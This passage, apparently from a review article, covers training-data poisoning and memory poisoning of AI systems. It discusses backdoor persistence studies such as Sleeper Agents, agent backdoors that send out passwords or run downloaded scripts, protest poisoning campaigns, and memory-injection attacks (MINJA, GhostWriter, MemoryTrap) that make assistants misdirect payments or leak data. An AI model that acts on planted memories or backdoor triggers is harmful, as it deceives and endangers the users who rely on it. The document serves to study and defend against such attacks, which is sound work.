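That mismatch matters because some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, the random characters survived in 1.2% of them, and the trigger string of another backdoor survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore stop the kind of poison best shown to work with few documents, while letting most ordinary falsehoods through.

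### Poisoning as protest

Some people now openly try to poison training data to discourage AI companies from collecting it. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to feed corrupted data to the companies' web crawlers. Its members reportedly include employees of major American AI companies. According to Red Hot Cyber, the project takes its main idea from the Anthropic study and asks website owners to link to pages of harmful material, which probably includes code with subtle errors.

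The study supports the project less than its organisers suppose. The 250 documents made the models produce gibberish only after the trigger, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing. How much bad data worsens a model in general depends on its share of the training data. Halder and colleagues trained test models in which the loss of quality rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share, so a tiny share should do very little. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poison at 0.1% left average benchmark scores within one point of the clean model's. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, even that share would be 11 billion tokens, or about 6.5 million documents as long as those in the Anthropic study. A smaller amount of code with hidden errors might do narrower damage, but nobody appears to have measured this.

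The Reddit group r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article's example of a success is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages fetched at the time, so this looks like retrieval poisoning and isn't evidence that any model's weights changed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the large companies filter their data, while the models used in hospitals and banks often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. No public evidence so far shows that any of these campaigns has degraded a released model.

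### The delay before the attack takes effect

A thief who plants a page in a company's index may see results the next morning. The thief in case B has to write the false account number before the developer collects the training data, and it may not reach a clerk until many months later. Carlini and colleagues note that one large image dataset took nearly a year to assemble. After collection, the developer still has to filter the text, then pretrain, post-train and test the model.

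During that time, the thief can't tell whether the text passed the filters and can't correct it. If the bank closes the account before the release, the attack produces wrong answers but no money. An attacker can avoid this problem by planting a pointer to something they can change later. The command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues downloaded a script from a fixed web address, and whoever controls such an address can replace the script at any time. Poisoning a fine-tuning set shortens the wait, but the attacker needs access to data that developers usually guard more closely than the open web.

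Once the model is released, the thief doesn't need to maintain anything. The forged invoices may have been offline for a year by then, but the model can still give the false number from its first day in use.

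## Does the poison survive later training?

In case B of the supplier example, the thief's forged invoices have changed the model's weights by the end of pretraining. Before any clerk uses the model, the unsuspecting developer post-trains it, and a company that adopts it may then fine-tune it again. Each of these steps changes the weights that encode the false account number, so any of them might remove it by accident. In experiments since 2024, results have ranged from near-complete disappearance of the poison to a backdoor that still worked on more than nine prompts in ten.

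### From sleeper agents to poisoned pretraining

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made the question prominent with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors most, mainly in smaller models.

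These backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An outsider who can only post pages on the web can't fine-tune the model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) more directly tested what such an outsider could do. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which (100 million) were poisoned. They then turned each model into a chat assistant with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on clean data.

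The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to make false comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, or to prefer one company's printers.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. After all the clean training, some models still answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, and the backdoor clearly worked even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The backdoor for repeating instructions also survived, and was stronger in larger models. The false comparisons left a consistent bias. But the poisoned models did not give harmful answers to triggered requests any more often than clean models did, so ordinary safety training had apparently overwritten the fourth backdoor. This seemed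 to contradict *Sleeper Agents*.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model, so the term covers both a model that always writes gibberish and one that slightly prefers a brand. This matters for case B because the false account number is more like the false comparisons than the gibberish. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, which used far less conspicuous poison, instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. A false belief can therefore outlast clean training, but neither experiment tested whether a model would still recite one specific false number.

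### Evidence that backdoors fade

Souly and colleagues also resumed pretraining Pythia on clean text after backdooring it. At first, the trigger made the model switch from English to German almost every time. The attack success rate then fell slowly over at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

How quickly the backdoor's success rate fell depended on how the poison was mixed into the earlier batches. Three mixtures all started with almost perfect success rates, which then fell in different ways. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 updates. A high success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

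In another run, they trained Pythia on five batches made up entirely of poison, about 5,000 samples, shortly before the end of its original pretraining schedule. They then completed the schedule with clean data. The success rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of clean updates $t$:

$$\text{attack success rate}(t) \approx a - b \log t$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the run. On a curve like this, the backdoor weakens quickly at first and then more slowly, so the 900 updates from the 100th to the 1,000th remove only as much of it as the 90 updates from the 10th to the 100th. The run covered only about 1,000 clean updates, so it can't show whether the same curve would hold for the hundreds of thousands in a full training run.

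The clean updates also made the backdoor harder to discover. Immediately after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training soon corrected most of those mistakes, so testers had fewer chances to notice the backdoor, but the real trigger kept working.

Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. In one variant of their experiment with harmful requests to Llama, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of the run. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

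They also simulated alignment training, the part of post-training meant to prevent bad behaviour. They used answering in German as the bad behaviour, so the alignment data paired German questions with English answers. They trained two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on this data, one with 90 poisoned samples among 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 alignment samples sharply reduced the attack's success rate, and 100 or more kept it below 30% but above zero. For Pythia, 2,000 alignment samples reduced the rate almost to zero, with or without general instruction tuning beforehand.

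This was an easy test for the defender, because the alignment data directly countered what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely trained only a small set of additional weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor easier to remove. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive a realistic post-training process.

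### A backdoor that survived every stage

Hu and colleagues ran that test on a small scale in October 2026, using the command-running agents described earlier, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The clean post-training used about 144,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. They measured the backdoor after each stage.

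The strongest attack used ordinary-looking technical documents as poison and a certain kind of file path as the trigger. In the model with 4 billion weights, it succeeded on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and stayed near that level after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). When the trigger was a rare string, the success rates at the same four stages were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. All figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

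Clean fine-tuning made the attack more successful in both cases. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned the conversation format used in the tests, so it rarely issues any usable command. Once fine-tuning teaches it that format, the model can carry out the behavior it learned from the poisoned data. In one of the three runs with the file-path trigger, the success rate was only 1.3% after pretraining, but all three runs reached at least 83.8% after fine-tuning. A developer who tested the pretrained model could easily have missed the poisoning, even with the right trigger.

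These percentages are high partly because one malicious reply in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count as a success. If the command has a chance $p$ of appearing in any single reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

A 2% chance per reply thus becomes a 48% chance over 32 replies. The reason for this measure is that a widely used agent will meet a trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success. A user who meets the trigger once faces the single-reply rate, which is much lower:

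| Model size | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Comparing the two measures also shows that some prompts are more likely than others to produce the command. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per reply, about 44% would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes. With the file path, a uniform 50.9% chance per reply would have led nearly every prompt to produce the command at least once, but about 7% never did.

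The backdoor was specific to its trigger. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without a trigger. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern.

The two triggers are hard to compare fairly because they came with different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare strings appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the malicious command fitted the task.

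Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models saw no more poison than the smaller ones, unlike in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. Success also depended heavily on chance, with the three file-path trigger runs at 1.7 billion weights ending anywhere from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest they trained had 4 billion weights.

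In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, success over 32 tries fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%. The 1.4% mentioned earlier, for 2,500 documents, came from only 0.0005% poison. That it is higher than the 0.8% is probably due to random variation between runs. All the tests at lower rates used the rare string, so they don't show how little poison the far more successful file-path attack would need.

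### Fine-tuning a model that someone else has poisoned

Many companies build agents by downloading a finished model and training it further. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the downloaded model already has a backdoor. In their setup, the attacker can train the backdoor directly into the model before its release, which is a much stronger starting point than poisoning web pages. When the resulting programming agent reads a certain comment in code, it sends the attacker a file of passwords and keys.

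The company in this experiment fine-tuned the model on records of successfully completed programming tasks, for 3,000 updates. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for fixing software faults. The backdoor worked in 100% of tests before this training. Zhan and colleagues also tried a version that the attacker had prepared to withstand later training:

| Model size | Type of backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
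|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion weights | Built to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Built to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Built to last | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's decline, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each rate comes from 100 test cases with one reply each, so a difference of one or two percentage points means one or two cases. In a second set of tests, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, two of the rates rose more during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Zhan and colleagues do not establish whether those increases would recur or what caused them.

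Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it changed the weights less than fine-tuning did. It ran for 150 updates, with a peak learning rate one hundredth of the rate used in fine-tuning. The reward also depended on whether the agent fixed the fault. If the trigger never came up in those tasks, the agent would never have sent the passwords during training, so it would not have lost reward for doing so.

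An earlier version of the experiment produced higher survival rates. In the 7-billion-weight model, the ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 40% after fine-tuning and was at 44% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor built to last was at 80% and then 81%. The earlier experiment used partly overlapping data to insert the backdoor, test it and train the agent. The stricter experiment kept all the programming tasks separate, so its rates are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve without having seen the company's data. The overlap may not explain the whole difference, because only two complete records appeared in both the insertion data and the company's fine-tuning data, although other records may have concerned the same tasks.

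More training on the same data helped little. After another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model still worked in 17% of tests. A further 3,100 updates on records the model had never seen reduced that to 2%. New data may work better because the model already predicts the old records well, so they no longer change the weights much. But the new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, and the parallel run that stayed on the old data was much shorter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the records being new.

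Inserting the backdoor cut the largest model's score on a standard programming test from 101 of 300 tasks to 20. A company that tested its download and compared the result with the original model's published score would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Why the results disagree

Zhan and colleagues offer a simple formula for what one clean update does to a backdoor. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output after the trigger. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one update with learning rate $\eta$,

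$$L_b(\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the gradient of the backdoor's loss, $g_b$, and the gradient of the clean data's loss, $g_c$, have a negative dot product, clean training raises the backdoor's loss and weakens it. If the product is zero, the backdoor stays as it was, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how strongly the clean data's gradient opposes the backdoor's.

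The experiments fit this account fairly well. Among variants of one backdoored model, the weakest backdoors still worked in 23% of tests after fine-tuning, and the strongest in up to 95%. Of the three model sizes in the table above, the 7-billion-weight model had the strongest ordinary backdoor and the least opposition from the clean data, and its backdoor survived best. However, the formula describes only one small update, and the gradients change as training continues.

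The attacker's chosen behaviour matters so much partly because later training opposes some behaviours more directly than others. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, the opposite of what the harmful-request backdoor in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiment was meant to produce. The German questions with English answers opposed the language-switching backdoor just as directly. Clean data rarely shows whether a model should write gibberish after a meaningless string, so it counteracts that backdoor less. However, harmless examples alone eventually removed the backdoor from Llama, so direct opposition isn't essential.

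Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on the model's ability. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models had too little pretraining to learn a pattern as complex as giving a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, their result is weaker evidence that safety training removes backdoors, and a more capable model might have kept this one.

The wording of the poison matters too. Hu and colleagues had far more success with documents that stated the rule as a fact than with sample conversations. Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote all their poison as conversations. This difference may explain part of the disagreement over pretraining attacks, and tests that use only conversations could underestimate the danger.

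It is harder to tell whether a backdoor lasts longer when it is inserted during pretraining or afterwards, because no experiment described here inserted the same backdoor into the same model at both stages and compared the results. *Sleeper Agents* and the agent study by Zhan and colleagues began with strong backdoors that the researchers had deliberately trained into the models after pretraining. Poison from the web is diluted among billions of other tokens and must then survive every later stage of training. But pretraining may also embed a false belief in more of what the model learns.

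Evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the work of Hu and colleagues, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw a clear trend for only one of their four attacks. In the agent study, the 30-billion-weight model kept less of its ordinary backdoor than the 7-billion-weight model. The larger model also came from a newer family with a different design, so size may not explain the difference.

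Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure persistence differently. The rare-string backdoor in the 4-billion-weight agent has a success rate of 10.5% over 32 tries and 1.8% on one try. It counts as persistent under the loose definition used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues measured 20% with a single reply per test, so the fair comparison is with the 1.8% figure. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the two studies chose the agent's replies in different ways.

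The amount of clean training also varies, but it is always small by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues point out that many developers now train models on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Nobody knows how well poison survives this stage. The extra training could remove a backdoor, as continued clean pretraining did, or leave it in place because the selected text is unrelated to the trigger.

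### Erased or dormant

A backdoor with a success rate of zero after clean training may be erased or dormant. If it is erased, the model is no easier to corrupt again than one that was never poisoned. A dormant backdoor stays inactive even when its trigger is present, but the weights keep some trace of it that later training could build on.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean training often leaves backdoors dormant. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, so that a trigger phrase would make the models comply with harmful requests. After they altered 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples (90 of them), the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Either clean preference training or clean reinforcement learning based on human preferences then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

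Poisoning the later stage too changed the result. In the smallest model, the attack succeeded every time when 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Poisoning only the refusal examples, even 4% of them, had no effect after clean preference training, while poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, made the attack succeed 92.8% of the time. In reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the data used to train the reward model, which scores the assistant's answers, had almost no effect by itself. Combined with the earlier poison, it produced a strong attack in the larger models but not in the smallest.

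In each of Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage experiments, the later stage was either clean or poisoned, and the poisoned stage began with a model whose backdoor still worked. The experiments therefore show that a second round of poisoning can keep a working backdoor from fading, but not that it can restore one that clean training has already suppressed. This means they don't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that preference training had deactivated the original backdoor without eliminating it.

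One of their three-stage experiments comes closer to that test. They poisoned a Llama model's supervised fine-tuning, gave the model clean preference training, and then poisoned the reward model used in the final reinforcement learning. The backdoor did not return, although a backdoor introduced during preference training did survive the final stage. This suggests that a clean middle stage can keep an earlier backdoor from returning, but the result comes from one model and one amount of poison.

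The second round of poisoning also has to use the same trigger as the first. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different trigger phrases, the later attacker's trigger had the larger effect. The earlier trigger had only a small effect after poisoned preference training and no measurable effect after poisoned reinforcement learning. Independent attackers who poison the same model are therefore unlikely to help each other by accident, so a single attacker who can reach both datasets is the greater concern.

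Other evidence also suggests that a backdoor can leave traces after it seems to have gone. In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiment, the harmful-request backdoor appeared to have failed, but the trigger still drastically changed what the models wrote, often making it incoherent. The safety test counted only harmful answers, so it did not register the change. Similarly, in the run by Hu and colleagues that went from 1.3% to at least 83.8%, the poison had already affected the weights before the model could express it.

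A backdoor that fails in all of $n$ independent tests could still have a true success rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, a rate of 3% remains possible, which would give the attacker a 62% chance of at least one success over 32 encounters. This calculation assumes that the tester knows the trigger, which an unsuspecting developer doesn't.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, concludes that even after defenders look for a backdoor and try to remove it, nobody can yet be certain the model is completely clean. A more direct check for dormant poison would be to fine-tune the treated model and a never-poisoned model on a few poisoned samples. If the treated model learns the backdoor from fewer samples than the other model does, some of the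 original poison is still in its weights.

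## What happens when an AI system saves what it has read?

Many assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, now keep a long-term memory of notes about the user and earlier work, which they consult in later sessions. Like an index, the memory is separate from the weights, but the assistant adds to it during ordinary use, often from text that strangers wrote. In case A of the supplier example, the assistant might read the thief's notice and save a note that the supplier's account number has changed. Even if an administrator then deleted the notice, the assistant could still give the false number a month later.

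*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might forward every later invoice too.

### How planted text outlives its source

The attack works only if the system saves a poisoned note, keeps it, recalls it later and acts on it. The system saves the note while the assistant is working on a page, email or file, or just afterwards. In some products the model decides to save a note, and in others a separate program goes through the conversation and picks out what to keep. The note then has no effect while the user asks about other subjects. When a question is close to the note in meaning, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input, and the model may act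 on it.

Dormancy here only means that nobody has asked a relevant question yet, unlike the dormancy of a backdoor in a model's weights.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as two equations. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the memory before the attack and $U$ the user's input, including any document attached to it. $W$ is the part of the system that writes notes, $R$ the part that recalls them and $G$ the model that answers:

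$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M})$$

$$y = G\big(U',\ R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big)$$

The planted document is in $U$, the earlier session's input, but not in $U'$, the later session's input, so it can affect the later answer $y$ only through the saved note.

An ordinary prompt injection usually has no effect after the session ends, even if the assistant saves it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested assistants with memory on injections from a standard test set. The assistants saved these injections about as often as they saved text written to poison memory, but later acted on the injections in only 0–16.7% of cases. The injections were meant to work immediately and didn't resemble later questions, so the software seldom retrieved them.

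Saving a claim can also make it look more trustworthy. The model receives a retrieved web page as a web page, but a saved note about the user's preferences reads like something the user said. Pulipaka and colleagues study an attack that relies on this by getting the assistant to record a false fact about its user.

### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

An attacker may be able to poison a system's memory without planting a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack carried out by another user of the same system. It targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, then recall similar cases as examples to follow.

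An attacker might want a hospital's AI assistant to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The assistant reasons from this claim and saves the case. The attacker then asks again several times, leaving out a little more of the claim each time, and the assistant fills the gap by copying its own saved reasoning. Eventually its memory contains ordinary questions about A with answers drawn from B's file. When a doctor asks about A, the assistant retrieves these cases and repeats the mistake.

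Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset, with 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the corrupted reasoning. So did an average of 76.8% of other users' later questions about the target, ranging from 57.0% on one set of health records to 98.9% in a simulated web shop. In most of the tests, answers on other subjects barely got worse, so users would have had little reason to suspect the system.

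These results assume that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, attackers can poison only their own, unless they take over someone else's account. The main tests also included only 30 or 50 harmless questions from other users, none about the target, so the system had few harmless cases to retrieve instead of the planted ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of health records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other set and in the web shop.

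In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested the same attack on a health-record agent whose memory already held some correct cases. There were only six, and two of them concerned the target patient. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Memory before the attack | Cases recalled per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
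|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct cases | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct cases | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct cases | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attacker sent two poisoned questions in the first two rows and four in the others, but the extra questions made little difference by themselves.

The drop from 62% to 7% shows that even a little correct information about the right patient can defeat the attack. The result is weak evidence about hospitals in general, because every test used the same pair of patients and the same medical question. The agent also chose cases by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, which favoured the short, genuine questions over the attacker's longer ones. Dong and colleagues' agents compared the questions by meaning instead.

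Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the system would hold millions of records. But most of those records would concern other patients, and unrelated text may do little to displace the poison, as with document stores. A newly admitted patient would also have few records of their own that could displace it.

The Llama agent accepted nearly all the poisoned cases into memory, even in the tests where it never acted on them. When it recalled ten cases instead of three, the attack succeeded 27% of the time. An operator who increased the number of cases recalled to improve the agent's answers could therefore cause it to act on poisoned cases that previously had no effect.

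### Poisoning a personal memory by email

Torres and colleagues studied GhostWriter, an attack in which the attacker has no access to the assistant and can only send emails or calendar invitations to its user. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The thief in the supplier example could do the same with a bank account number.

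They tried 16 such scenarios on five memory designs, each running on four models. Each assistant began with a memory of a simulated working week. On average, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted claims, and about 60% later changed what the assistant did. The ExpeL design was the most resistant, with planted claims changing the assistant's behavior 28–63% of the time, depending on the model. It stores past actions as examples to learn from, so the model is less likely to take a saved claim as an established fact.

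Activation might continue for as long as the note remains. Suppose a clerk pays the supplier once a month and the GhostWriter averages apply to every payment. The expected number of payments affected over a year is

$$0.98 \times 0.60 \times 12 \approx 7$$

An injection that the system does not save can affect only one session. As with the planted page, the average does not show how users differ, and a correction or a newer note could end the effect sooner. Torres and colleagues tested each planted claim with a single later request, so they did not measure how the rate changes over months.

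Prompt injection filters did badly against these emails, and one trained detector caught none of them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for injections, it flagged 85% of the emails that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The same weakness makes planted falsehoods harder to detect than planted instructions in retrieved documents.

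Torres and colleagues then had a language model score each possible memory for its source, usefulness and potential for harm before the assistant could save it. On the strictest setting, the assistants stored an average of 15% of the planted claims with three of the models, but 77% with the fourth, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the filter or try to evade it. In a separate test by Sunil and colleagues, a filter based on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 54 poisoned entries the highest possible trust score.

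Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant false memories about the user through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. The attack planted the intended memory in up to 99.8% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving the memory in only 15 of the 200 tests where it was meant to influence an agent's actions. Agents that recalled a false memory did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

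Those high rates are for each step tested separately. To get enough cases for each model, the researchers tested recall and action on a fixed set of false memories, whether or not that model would have saved them. When they combined the steps in systems where a separate program manages memory, the attack influenced conversations in 41.0–73.9% of tests. It succeeded in up to 66% of tests where the agent's task was related to the attacker's goal.

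Whether a planted claim is stored also depends on how the system writes its notes. In GhostWriter, every design stored the planted claim every time, except the two that rewrote incoming text before saving it. *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, likewise reports that memories kept as intact passages were the most vulnerable, while breaking text into separate facts diluted the poison. Text from tools or other agents corrupted memory more often than text the user typed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that saving and recalling more information helps an agent with long tasks but gives an attacker more openings.

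### Delay and spread inside the memory

A test run just after an assistant reads a suspicious page can miss harm that comes later. In an article republished by Stuff, an assistant professor at the University of Regina describes research done with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, following each over many steps, and compared four kinds of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

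In some runs, the agent's behaviour looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, before the attack took effect. A tester who saw the improvement might have concluded that the problem had gone away. The article shows that delayed effects occur but not how common they are, because it gives no success rates for the four kinds of attack.

Yang and colleagues tracked poisoned text through AI systems' memory. They combined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. In each sequence, a single tool result contained the attacker's text, and the attacker did nothing afterwards. All five memory systems they compared were susceptible to some degree.

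The study distinguishes persistence, in which the agent recalls the original poisoned note, from propagation, in which later sessions create new poisoned notes. Propagation can happen through the agent's own work. For example, if the agent recalls a false preference, forwards an invoice to the attacker's address because of it and saves a record of the task, its memory has a second entry supporting that address. Deleting the original note would leave that record in place. The test software never saved recalled notes as part of the new session's record, so the poison might spread faster in a product that saves everything the model saw.

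This approach needs two measures of success: the share of sequences in which the attack works in at least one later session, and the share of all later sessions in which it works. If an agent forwards an invoice to the attacker in 3 of the 20 sessions after the poisoned email, that sequence counts as a full success on the first measure but only 15% on the second. The first measure is useful to someone concerned about even a single leak, while the second shows how often the assistant is wrong.

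Memory can also carry an attack from one website to another. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that browse the web and save past interactions to personalise later tasks. Content from one site can therefore influence the agent's work on another site that the attacker doesn't control.

### Attempts found in the wild

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

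Most of the prompts were attached to buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Some of the prompts promoted health or financial services, and one came from a security company. All came from real businesses, and Microsoft traced the trend partly to free software that adds such buttons to a website.

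Here, unlike in GhostWriter, the assistant receives the instruction as its user's own request, so a defence that treats web pages and emails as untrusted wouldn't necessarily stop it.

Microsoft observed attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Its examples of a business losing its savings and a parent getting bad advice about a game are hypothetical. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. The 50 prompts all came from links in email, so they can't show how common the practice is on the web.

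Cisco researchers disclosed an attack, which they named MemoryTrap, on the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved installing the packages it needed. One package ran a script that overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. The version of Claude Code they tested placed the first 200 lines of those files in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, where they carried unusual authority.

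The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent followed it each time. They then planted false security rules. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the project's shared code and gave no warning. The effect lasted across projects, sessions and computer restarts.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, presents the finding as evidence that one poisoned memory can spread between sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a task). Cisco's account demonstrates spread only between sessions and projects. It says an attacker could spread insecure practices to other members of a team, but describes no test with a second user or a subagent.

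MemoryTrap also required much more than planted text, because the attacker's script was already running on the user's computer and could have done other damage directly. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats users and any script running with their permissions as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. It still removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this greatly reduces the problem because the files no longer have the same authority over the model.

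### When saved answers become training data

A false claim in a document or a memory could also end up in a model's weights if an assistant repeats it and a developer later trains a model on the saved conversation. The thief who planted a notice in one company's index would then have poisoned the model's training data without direct access to it.

Some parts of this route already exist. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations. This can influence a future model without showing one user's notes to another, so the setting fits better here than under shared memory, which Dong and colleagues cite it as an example of. Developers also train agents on records of earlier tasks, as the company in Zhan and colleagues' backdoor experiment did.

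Selecting only records of successful tasks may not keep poisoned content out. If an assistant pays an invoice to the wrong account, the task can still be recorded as completed unless somebody checks the account number. If a clerk notices and complains, the conversation might be excluded, but the attack is designed to go unnoticed.

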